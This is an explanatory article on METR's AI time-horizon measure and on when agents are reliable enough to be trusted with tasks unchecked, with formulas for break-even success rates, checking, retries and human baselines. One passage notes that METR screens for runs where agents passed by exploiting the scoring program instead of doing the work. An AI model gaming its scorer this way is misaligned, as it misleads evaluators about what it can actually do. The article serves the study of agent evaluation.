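# What evidence would show that an AI agent can be trusted with a task 99% of the time

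## What does a 50% time horizon measure?

An AI agent is an AI model together with software that gives it tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and runs it step by step through a task. Agents write programs, analyse data and carry out experiments, often with nobody watching each step, so anyone thinking of giving one a task needs to know roughly how likely it is to succeed. Benchmark scores are a poor guide because an agent that passes 70% of one set of tests may pass 20% of another, and an outsider can't tell from either score how hard the tests were. In 2025 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI systems, proposed a measure that uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person takes to do the same task.

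A task's human time is how long a person takes to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the human time at which the agent's expected success rate is 50%. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed in about half of its attempts at tasks that take a person two hours, more often on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones. Horizons for other percentages are defined the same way, and a higher percentage gives a shorter horizon. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80%, and says it cannot fit one for 99% without a much larger and cleaner set of tasks.

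### The tasks

Most of the figures in circulation come from the January 2026 version of METR's task suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). This version raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The original 170 included 97 software tasks of one minute to 30 hours from a collection called HCAST, seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each from another called RE-Bench, and 66 single steps of a programmer's work that take one to 30 seconds.

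One of the shortest tasks is to pick out the shell script from a list of four file names, which takes a person three seconds. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-chip code that makes a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an example from the top of the range, which takes about 30 hours. The agent has to repair the control algorithm of a four-wheeled robot so that it follows curved paths quickly even when its wheels slip.

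All of these are self-contained. The instructions hold what a competent stranger needs, and a program can check the result.

In November 2026 METR moved to a new set of tasks, TH2 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the additions include more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times. Some call for judgment, where models did worse than at coding. Measuring such long times directly would be difficult. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's reckoning a single timed attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to make it.

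### Timing people and running agents

METR timed people on most tasks in TH1.1. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. For the original suite, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and used researchers' estimates instead for 21 tasks. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for only the successful attempts (for two attempts, the square root of the product of their times). One very slow person raises a geometric mean less than an ordinary average. METR later noted that using ordinary averages would have made the times about 25% higher.

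The people timed on each task are new to it, much as a new hire or a freelancer would be, so their times can be much longer than an insider's. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a few issues in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. At that ratio, a task that takes METR's testers two hours would take an insider about 7 to 24 minutes. The agents' success on those issues was consistent with the contractors' times, but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

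METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the procedure for testing agents. Staff first try a new model on a small development set to choose the software around it and clear up spurious failures. They then launch six independent runs on each task in a larger test set (the original paper used about eight). A run is one attempt at one task, and it ends when the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it may process.

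METR counts every run as a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only those two outcomes. For tasks that produce a score, METR sets the pass mark at human level. On HCAST tasks, this is the target that the human testers aimed for, and on RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. METR also checks for runs that the agent passed by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide which to rescore.

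### The success curve

For each agent, METR now has a list of tasks, each with a human time and a record of passes and fails. To these data it fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians commonly use for yes-or-no outcomes. This is the agent's success curve:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and h and β are numbers fitted to each agent's results. The 50% horizon is h. When t equals h, t/h is 1, so the success rate is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. The slope, β, measures how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the agent succeeds on a third of tasks twice as long as its horizon and on two thirds of tasks half as long. If β is 2, those rates become one fifth and four fifths. The larger β is, the more abruptly the agent goes from dependable to failing as tasks get longer. When β is small, its failures are spread over tasks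 of every length.

The formula uses t and h only as a ratio. Doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by 2^β, whether the length goes from five minutes to ten or from five hours to ten.

Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the bracket is 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25, so the 80% horizon is h × 0.25^(1/β). tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's results for GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, which had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These differ by a factor of about 5.5, which corresponds to a β of about 0.815. The same curve gives GPT-5 a success rate of about 66% on one-hour tasks and 89% on ten-minute ones. The curve is also symmetrical, so the 20% horizon is longer than h by the same factor that the 80% horizon is shorter. For GPT-5, that puts the 20% horizon at about 12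 and a half hours.

METR groups similar tasks into families, because results on them tend to agree, and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of nine tasks therefore counts as much as three unrelated tasks. To estimate the uncertainty, METR resamples its data at random 10,000 times, drawing families, then tasks within them, then runs, and repeats the whole fit each time. The published 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting estimates.

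A curve of this shape assumes that task difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve without that assumption to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere the relationship was close to linear. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in the flat range, where a small difference in success rate corresponds to a large difference in human time.

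### Two misreadings

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person. People often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work alone, but running for two days without stopping would not give an agent a two-day horizon. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would build up by trial. A series of short tasks doesn't count as a long task either. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split them up. METR's idea of a long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier repairs.

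The 50% refers to tasks like those in METR's suite, so an eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent could take over half of all eight-hour jobs. Most jobs differ from these tasks in that they involve other people, knowledge built up over months, and results that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks in their suite on 16 features that make work "messier", such as limited resources or surroundings that change while the agent works. They found that among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. Even within the suite, the 50% is an average over tasks near an agent's horizon, some of which it completes every time and others never.

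### Where the figures stand

The most recent figures come from the November 2026 update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, which is longer than anything in TH1.1, so the one-week estimate depends heavily on the new tasks. It is also a round number reported second-hand, and the error bars on earlier models suggest that it is uncertain.

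Those error bars had been growing for a year. In late 2025 METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In early 2026 it estimated about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval widened because the suite had too few tasks that the model could not do. Locating the 50% point on a success curve requires failures on longer tasks as well as successes on shorter ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the suite's 19 tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to around eight hours or 20 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements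 above 16 hours were unreliable with TH1.1.

Time horizons at 80% are far lower. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 27 minutes for Opus 4.5. In the few months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon doubled but the 80% horizon hardly moved. The formula may partly explain this. It describes the whole curve with two numbers, so when a model begins to succeed occasionally on very long tasks, the slope gets flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon even if the model has become no worse at short tasks. METR acknowledges this and says that the 80% figure began as something of an afterthought.

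Over longer periods, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Kwa and colleagues found that between 2019 and early 2025 the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, and the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter throughout. Growth has since sped up. Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten in a year, compared with about 3.4 for doubling every 207 days.

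The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours, before allowing for the choice of tasks.

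## Why is a 50% success rate not enough to hand a task over?

Even a precise measurement of an agent's 50% horizon would not be enough to decide which tasks to give it. Thomas Kwa, a lead author of the time-horizon paper, explains in a list of the measure's limitations (METR, 2026) that an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours is not ready to take over every task shorter than eight hours. If mistakes on a task are serious and hard to spot, the task may be worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Kwa doesn't derive the 98%, but a short calculation shows where such a number comes from.

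### The break-even success rate

Suppose a person can either do a task or hand it to an agent and use whatever comes back without looking at it. Let H be the cost of doing the task oneself, C the cost of delegating it, L the loss from a failure that nobody notices, and p the agent's success rate. Doing the task costs H. Delegating it costs C every time, plus L whenever the agent fails, so delegation is cheaper on average when

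C + (1 − p) × L < H

or, solving for p, when

p > 1 − (H − C)/L

When the agent succeeds, delegation saves H − C, the cost of doing the task yourself minus the cost of delegating it. Delegation breaks even when the failure rate equals that saving divided by the loss from a failure. If a task costs $100 to do and $10 to delegate, and an unnoticed failure costs $5,000, the saving is $90 and the break-even failure rate is 90/5,000, or 1.8%. The agent therefore has to succeed more than 98.2% of the time. With an agent that succeeds half the time, the average cost would be $2,510.

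For the same task, the break-even rate depends heavily on the loss:

| Loss from an unnoticed failure | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|
| $100 | 10% |
| $180 | 50% |
| $900 | 90% |
| $5,000 | 98.2% |
| $9,000 | 99% |
| $90,000 | 99.9% |

An agent that succeeds 50% of the time is good enough to use unchecked only if a failure costs less than twice what delegation saves. If a failure costs a hundred times the saving, the task needs a 99% success rate. So no single success rate counts as reliable for every task. The research group Epoch AI suggested that real tasks often need 95% or more, but said the right figure in general is unclear.

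C is easy to underestimate because it includes the time spent explaining the task. People still write their own emails, even though most take well under an hour, and Epoch AI attributes this partly to AI models not knowing the sender's schedule, preferences or earlier conversations. Explaining less saves time but makes failure more likely. GPT-5 did worse on *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, when Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average.

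L depends on who bears the loss. An employee who hands a report to an agent may lose little if the report is wrong, while the employer loses a client. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, modeled a worker who chooses between doing a task, delegating it with a check and delegating it without one. The worker's best choice changes abruptly at certain thresholds, so two workers who differ only slightly in their ability to spot errors may behave very differently. Because the worker and the employer weigh costs and failures differently, a rational worker can delegate too much and check too little from the employer's point of view, even when the AI has made the worker better off.

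The formula also assumes that the person would never fail. If people fail at the same task 5% of the time, and their failures cause the same loss, the break-even rate drops by five percentage points.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculated how large the loss from a wrong answer can be before an AI tool is no longer worth using. One example is an experiment that gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and a brief introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes each but produced 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred. GPT-4 was therefore worth using only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes, and a wrong recommendation to a client usually takes longer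 than that to fix.

### What changes if someone checks the work

The best argument for delegating at 50% is that people don't have to use an agent's work unseen. Suppose a person checks every result, catches every failure and does the failed tasks by hand. A failure then costs H, the price of doing the task, instead of L. If C now includes the check, delegation costs C + (1 − p) × H on average, which is less than H when

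p > C/H

If checking raises the cost of delegating the $100 task from $10 to $20, delegation breaks even at a 20% success rate. At 50%, delegating costs $70 on average, and the $5,000 loss never occurs.

In GDPval, tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, and reviewing an AI model's attempt took 109 minutes. The models needed only a few minutes, so C/H was about 27% or 28%. Patwardhan and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if expert graders preferred it to a human expert's work. GPT-4o succeeded 12.5% of the time, so an expert who tried it first on every task would have worked at 0.87 times normal speed. With o4-mini, which succeeded 29.1% of the time, the expert would have roughly broken even, at 1.02 times normal speed. With GPT-5, which succeeded 39% of the time, the expert would have worked at 1.12 times normal speed.

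Later models did better. GPT-5.2 tied with or beat the experts 72% of the time, a figure Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania used in One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*. He estimated that using the model would save an average of three hours on a seven-hour task if checking took an hour. The formula gives about four hours, before subtracting the time spent writing the instructions.

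It is also pessimistic to assume that a failed task must be redone from scratch. METR (2025) reviewed 15 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) that an agent had written. Those that passed the human-written tests needed about 26 minutes of work before a project could accept them, compared with the 1.3 hours people had taken to do the original work. If repairs are that quick, an agent that never gets a task completely right can still save time.

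A 50% success rate, or even a lower one, is enough if a person can catch every failure with little effort. But catching every failure can be hard. In the same 15 pull requests, code that passed the tests was still not ready to use.

### How good the check has to be

Suppose the check never rejects good work but catches only a share c of the failures. The work that gets through consists of all the successes, p, and the failures that the check missed, (1 − p)(1 − c). The share of accepted work that is wrong is therefore

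(1 − p)(1 − c) / [p + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

Suppose a check catches 95% of failures and passes all correct work. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, 1.2% of the work that passes is wrong (0.01/0.81). If it succeeds 50% of the time, 4.8% is wrong (0.025/0.525).

| Agent's success rate | Accepted work that is wrong, if the check catches 95% of failures | Share of failures the check must catch for 1% wrong |
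|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8% | 99.0% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 96.0% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 90.9% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 80.8% |
| 98% | 0.1% | 50.5% |

To get 99% reliable work out of an agent that succeeds 50% of the time, a person needs a check that catches about 99% of its failures. Showing that the check is this reliable takes just as much evidence as showing that an agent is 99% reliable, although a weak agent produces plenty of failures to test the check on.

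A better check generally takes longer. Lijo treats checking as a search in which each further minute has the same chance of finding an error that remains. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, catching 95% of errors takes 15 minutes and catching 99% takes 23. A sensible checker stops when another minute of looking is likely to save less than a minute, and the chance that an error remains at that point is the same for a good agent and a bad one. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to fix and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through. The checker should stop when the chance of a remaining error is 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Reaching that point takes about 20 minutes with a 50% agent and 16 with an 80% agent. In this model, a better agent therefore saves time but doesn't make the delivered work more reliable until the agent is good enough to go unchecked.

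This supports the case for quick checks, provided that the checker is told the agent's true error rate. Lijo tested what happens when the stated rate is too low. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed 40 one-page briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, and could look up any figure in the original. Twelve of the briefs contained a planted error. The reviewer caught every error when the instructions gave the true error rate, 30%. When they gave 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs and missed nine of the twelve errors. It corrected every wrong figure it looked up. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. An agent's reputation for reliability can therefore reduce the share of errors that a checker catches.

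In tests, AI code reviewers have caught well under 95% of wrong changes. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 changes that agents had made to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the benchmark's own tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. Each model accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes at every effort setting. The models also rejected good work in 27 of 315 reviews, which adds to the work of checking. By the paper's count, about 17% of the Django changes that pass the ordinary tests fail the stricter ones. A reviewer that caught 55% of these would reduce the share to about 8%.

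These figures may make the reviewers look worse than they are. The ordinary tests had already removed the easy failures, and for 32 of the 55 wrong changes the stricter test may require something nobody asked for. But Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a different method in *CR-Bench-v2*. They gave AI reviewers real pull requests known to have introduced a bug, and the best systems found the bug about a third of the time. The strongest model they tested was GPT-5.2, which newer models have overtaken. They concluded that AI reviewers should assist human reviewers and not decide alone what to accept.

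Human reviewers may not be the answer either. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that people approve agents' code because it looks right and passes the tests, and because examining it properly takes too much effort. It proposes having a second agent review the code and call in a person when it is unsure or the stakes are high. Agents already do much of the reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined agents' pull requests in popular software projects and found that, among those with a recorded review, agents alone had reviewed 59% and people alone 10%. Human review also takes longer when the code is AI-written. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of comments on such code than on code written by people.

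Some checks are good enough to rely on. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a chip company that tested so thoroughly that engineers didn't review one another's code by default. The company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. That bug rate is the right kind of evidence because it counts the errors that reached users. Achieving it took specialists who had spent their careers on testing.

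A check also has to be tested on work as hard as the real workload. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic and manual scoring of mathematical solutions. Flawed solutions passed the automatic check more often on harder problems, so a catch rate measured on easy tasks is likely to be too high for harder ones.

### Trying again

Each attempt by an agent costs little, so another way to make up for a low success rate is to run the agent repeatedly and keep a result that passes the check. If each run of a 50% agent were independent, seven runs would produce at least one success 99.2% of the time. For the final result to be 99% reliable, the check must recognize the success, the runs must be independent, and failed runs must do no harm. An agent can't simply start again after it has emailed a customer or issued a refund.

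An imperfect check puts a ceiling on what retrying can achieve. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, pointed out that another run is just as likely as the last to produce a wrong answer that the check accepts. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, worked out the probability of ending up with a correct answer when the system picks at random from the accepted ones:

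(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

Here N is the number of runs, s is the chance that the check accepts a run, and a is the chance that a run is both correct and accepted. For a 50% agent with the 95% check, a is 0.5 and s is 0.525. The chance of getting a correct answer is 50% with one run, 85% with three and 94.7% with seven, but it never exceeds 95.2%, however many runs are allowed. The remaining 4.8% is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the same figure as before. Stroebl and colleagues found in their experiments that the best number of attempts was often below ten, because the harm from wrong answers eventually outweighed the benefit of trying again.

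Runs are not independent either, since an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solved a set of mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would have a 96% chance of solving a problem at least once in ten tries. Iyengar found that the actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved about a third of the problems. Adding more checkers also helps less than it would if their errors were independent. On another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges.

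Retrying also takes time and money, mostly for the checks. If a person reviews every attempt, another is worth making only if p is still above C/H. In GDPval's calculation, retrying raised the expert's speed with GPT-5 from 1.12 to 1.39 times normal, but lowered it with GPT-4o from 0.87 to 0.46 times normal.

Brooker (2026) accepts the case for retrying when tasks are simple, automatic checks are reliable and no one is waiting for the result, but thinks such tasks are not that common. A person who has to try ten times for one success concludes that the agent is no good. Before retries can count toward a 99% claim, someone has to measure how often the agent succeeds on each task over repeated runs, and how often the check accepts a wrong result on those same tasks.

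### Declining tasks

An agent could also hand back the tasks it is likely to fail. If an agent that succeeds on 50% of tasks could identify exactly which ones it would fail, it could decline slightly fewer than half of all tasks and succeed on 99% of the rest. A person would do the declined tasks, so the saving would be smaller, but the work the agent delivered would be reliable.

Whether an agent with a 50% success rate can be trusted with a task depends on how well its confidence separates successes from failures. At every step, that confidence should be an estimate of the chance that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that asking whether the current step is correct makes little sense in a long task, where several different steps might each lead to a good result.

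Recent results are encouraging but fall short of 99%. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), dropping the 10% of attempts with the lowest confidence raised accuracy on the rest by an average of 4.8 percentage points. The best case was Gemini 3.5 Flash on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate everyday apps, where accuracy rose from 80.5% to 89.2%. Dropping only failures would have raised it to 89.4%, so nearly all the dropped attempts there were failures. Identifying safe tasks is harder than identifying likely failures. The most confident tenth of answers was 98% correct, still short of 99%, and half of all errors were outside the least confident fifth. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents have become better at stating their average chance of success but not clearly better at telling which tasks they will fail.

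People can also decline tasks on the agent's behalf, by delegating only the kinds it has handled well so far. But using the same attempts to choose the tasks and measure the success rate can overstate the agent's reliability. Lijo gives the example of an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task. Someone tries it ten times on each task and labels a task safe if at least nine attempts succeed. By luck alone, 38% of the tasks get the label, and their recorded success rate is 93%, although the true rate is still 80%. Measuring the success rate on a separate set of attempts avoids this error. A 99% claim that relies on declining tasks must also state the share declined, since an agent can reach almost any success rate by accepting only the easiest work.

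### Chains of tasks

Much real work is a series of steps, each using the result of the one before. If every step has to succeed and failures are independent, an agent that succeeds on each step with probability p will complete n steps with probability p^n. When p is 99%, this falls to about 50% after 69 steps and 37% after 100. When p is 80%, it falls to about 50% after only three steps. To complete a chain of 100 steps 99% of the time, an agent would need to succeed on 99.99% of the steps.

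In a post on the forum LessWrong, Adams argued on these grounds that METR should test for a 99.9% success rate as well as 50% and 80%. Adams compared the problem to self-driving cars, where engineers have more or less solved each component but the whole system is still not dependable enough.

Errors don't always accumulate like this. One reply to Adams pointed out that few people hit the right key more than 99.9% of the time, but that this hardly matters because they correct their typos. If an agent notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, the effective success rate of a step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and a chain of 69 steps succeeds 93% of the time. METR's success rates already include recovery within a task, since METR scores only the final result. The danger is greatest when one task's output is passed to the next and nobody checks it. Another reply in the thread argued that most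 tasks in AI research don't need much reliability anyway. By the break-even formula, that is true wherever a failed attempt does no damage beyond wasting some computing time.

### Assistance and automation

The arguments for and against 50% are largely about two different uses of an agent: assistance, where a person reviews the work and remains responsible for it, and automation, where the work goes straight into use. Princeton researchers consider moderate reliability enough for a coding assistant, but say an agent that deals with customers or manages a database can't be allowed to fail unpredictably 10% of the time.

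GDPval's figures show that most of the possible speedup from an agent comes from skipping the expert's review, and skipping it requires strong evidence that the agent is reliable. If an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each attempt and redoes every failure, an agent that succeeds half the time would make the expert about 1.3 times as fast. Lijo calculates that even a perfect agent could not make the expert more than 3.6 times as fast, because the review would still take 109 minutes. GPT-5 by itself was 90 times as fast as the experts. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their calculation leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes. Graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, for example because of a wrong diagnosis or advice that would cause physical harm. These are less than 2% of all its attempts, but without a review all of them would be used.

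In an August 2025 survey by Anthropic, its employees also reported a gap between using AI and handing work over to it. They reported using Claude in 60% of their work, but most said they could fully delegate no more than 20%. Anthropic has since surveyed about 9,700 Claude users, and The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports the results. About a third thought AI could handle 30% to 60% of their tasks, 14% said 60% to 90%, and about 4% thought it could do their whole job. These answers are opinions about what AI could do, and they don't show that anyone would stop checking its work.

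As agents improve, the human share of the work may also shrink more slowly than their failure rate. Kwa warns that an agent needing half as many interventions will still need more than half as much human work, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complex. Suppose a person used to step in ten times a day for six minutes each, an hour in all. If a better agent needs help only five times but each problem takes ten minutes to fix, the person still spends 50 minutes. To measure how much time an agent saves, METR would need detailed logs or screen recordings that show how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and doing parts of the task by hand. A time horizon doesn't include that data.

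## Do people reach 99% on the same tasks?

Most of the break-even rates in the last section assume that a person would do the task correctly, but people often got METR's tasks wrong or gave up. Kwa and colleagues report that testers succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, which take a minute or more. An appendix gives the number of attempts as about 460, which would make the success rate 62%. On tasks that take seconds, METR's own staff succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%), but METR had already dropped five such tasks because more than one person failed them.

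METR also fitted a success curve to the testers' results, as it does for agents. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on LessWrong, gives the fitted values: a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and, in the notation used above, a slope β of about 0.55. Here is that curve next to GPT-5's:

| Human time | METR's testers | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 93% | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 78% | 89% |
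| 1 hour | 57% | 66% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 17% |

The testers' actual results were close to this. Epoch AI puts them at about 100% on four-second tasks and 50% on one-hour tasks.

Taken literally, the curve gives people a 99% horizon of 1.3 seconds, which is implausibly short for professional programmers. A fitted curve is poorly supported near 99%, for people as for agents. There are also good reasons to think that these testers were less reliable than professionals are at their jobs.

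### Why the testers failed

METR paid testers bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other testers, so someone who was stuck could often earn more by making a quick guess or by giving up and moving on to another task. Other testers lacked the expertise for a particular task or stopped for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* adds that METR mostly cut attempts off at eight hours. Because METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, Kwa and colleagues would have expected a human horizon of around eight hours. They consider the measured horizon of an hour and a half artificially low.

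The testers were also new to the work. In recordings of 50 attempts, they spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding. A maintainer made one of the fixes to METR's own code in 20 minutes, and METR could use the result as it was. A contractor spent 113 minutes on the same fix, and the code still needed changes.

People fail on RE-Bench partly because the pass mark is the average human score, and a large share of any group will usually score below the group's average.

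Some of the failures reflect the difficulty of the tasks. In episode 47 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026), METR's David Rein said that when someone with reasonable expertise fails, the task is probably harder, but that METR would need more people per task to use this information. Agents can also fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. Kwa and colleagues found that in half of 32 failed runs, o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, had given up early or submitted an answer without checking it.

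### Where the human and AI curves cross

The LessWrong post argues that even imperfect human data make a better standard than a fixed 50% or 80%, which has no known connection to what people achieve. It proposes a human-relative horizon, the human time at which an agent's success curve crosses the testers' curve. If the testers' curve has a 50% horizon of h_H and a slope of β_H, the two cross at

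t = (h^β / h_H^β_H)^(1/(β − β_H))

GPT-5 and the human testers were equally reliable on tasks of about 4.5 hours. GPT-5 was more reliable on shorter tasks and less reliable on longer ones. Both succeeded only 36% of the time on the 4.5-hour tasks, so an agent can match these testers and still be far from dependable.

The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, much faster than the 50% horizon, which doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. But much of the difference comes from the shape of the human curve. If agents' slopes stay the same, the crossing point grows in proportion to h^(β/(β − β_H)), where h is the 50% horizon. With GPT-5's slope the exponent is about 3.1, so each doubling of the 50% horizon raises the crossing point more than eightfold. The crossing point would then double every 2.2 months, close to the reported 1.9, even if agents improved no faster than the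 50% horizon shows.

The result therefore depends on how quickly human success falls with task length, and the testers' early exits distort that rate. The post considers two hypothetical groups of stronger testers, who succeed on 50% or 80% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. The middle column below shows the same calculation for these groups, and the last column shows the post's own projections.

| Human success at 16 hours | Doubling time of the crossing point, with GPT-5's slope | Projected date when AI beats people at every length |
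|---|---|---|
| 22% (measured) | 2.2 months | September 2026 |
| 50% | 3.7 months | December 2026 |
| 80% | 5.4 months | April 2027 |

The projected dates move by only a few months, which the post counts in the measure's favor. The dates come from fitting a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date, and the post warns that the statistical support for such a curve depends on which models are included.

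The horizons of individual models are far less robust. Claude Opus 4.5 has a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or over 800,000 years. If people succeeded on half of 16-hour tasks, it would be 36 minutes. The post cautions against taking the larger figure literally. That figure is so large because Opus 4.5's slope, about 0.58, is almost the same as the testers', and the formula divides by the difference. If the slope were 5% steeper and the 50% horizon stayed the same, the result would be about eight million minutes. In March 2026, METR corrected an error of this kind, which had made its fitted curves slightly too shallow.

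A model that is less reliable on short tasks can also have a longer human-relative horizon. On their fitted curves, Opus 4.5 fails about 4% of one-minute tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fails 1.4%. Opus 4.5's horizon is still a billion times longer because its curve is flatter, but anyone who needs an agent to succeed 99% of the time would want the opposite ranking.

The post is more convincing when it says that people may be unable to maintain a fixed success rate on very long tasks. Extending the human curve gives a success rate of 15% on tasks that take a working week and about 3% on tasks that take a month. The latest agents succeed about half the time on week-long tasks. The human and agent figures come from different sets of tasks, but outperforming METR's testers now looks like an easy standard to meet.

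People fall well short of 99% on some other tasks. *OS-Marathon* (2026) tested people and agents on long, repetitive computer tasks. People completed 83% of them, and the best agent, which used GPT-5.4, completed 12%, so the agent would have failed even if the bar were the human rate.

### Slips on simple tasks

People might still reach 99% on work that is easy for them. Alexander Barry of METR refers to research on human reliability that suggests people fail at trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 times. He used this to cap agents' predicted success at 99.5% in one version of METR's model, but says he did not consider the exact number carefully. He doesn't name a study, so it is unclear which tasks and people the range describes.

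Engineers developed this kind of research to estimate how often an operator would close the wrong valve, press the wrong button or get a sum wrong. Some of the published figures are estimates by experienced managers, not based on large numbers of observed errors. Barry's range is best treated as a rough guide to slips in routine work.

METR's staff did not reach 99% even on tasks that take a few seconds. They failed 13 of 249 attempts, or 5%, which is at least five times the rates in Barry's range. However, they were working against a timer and couldn't change their answers to multiple-choice questions. On the same tasks, GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 98%, and the newer o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 100%, rounded to the nearest percent.

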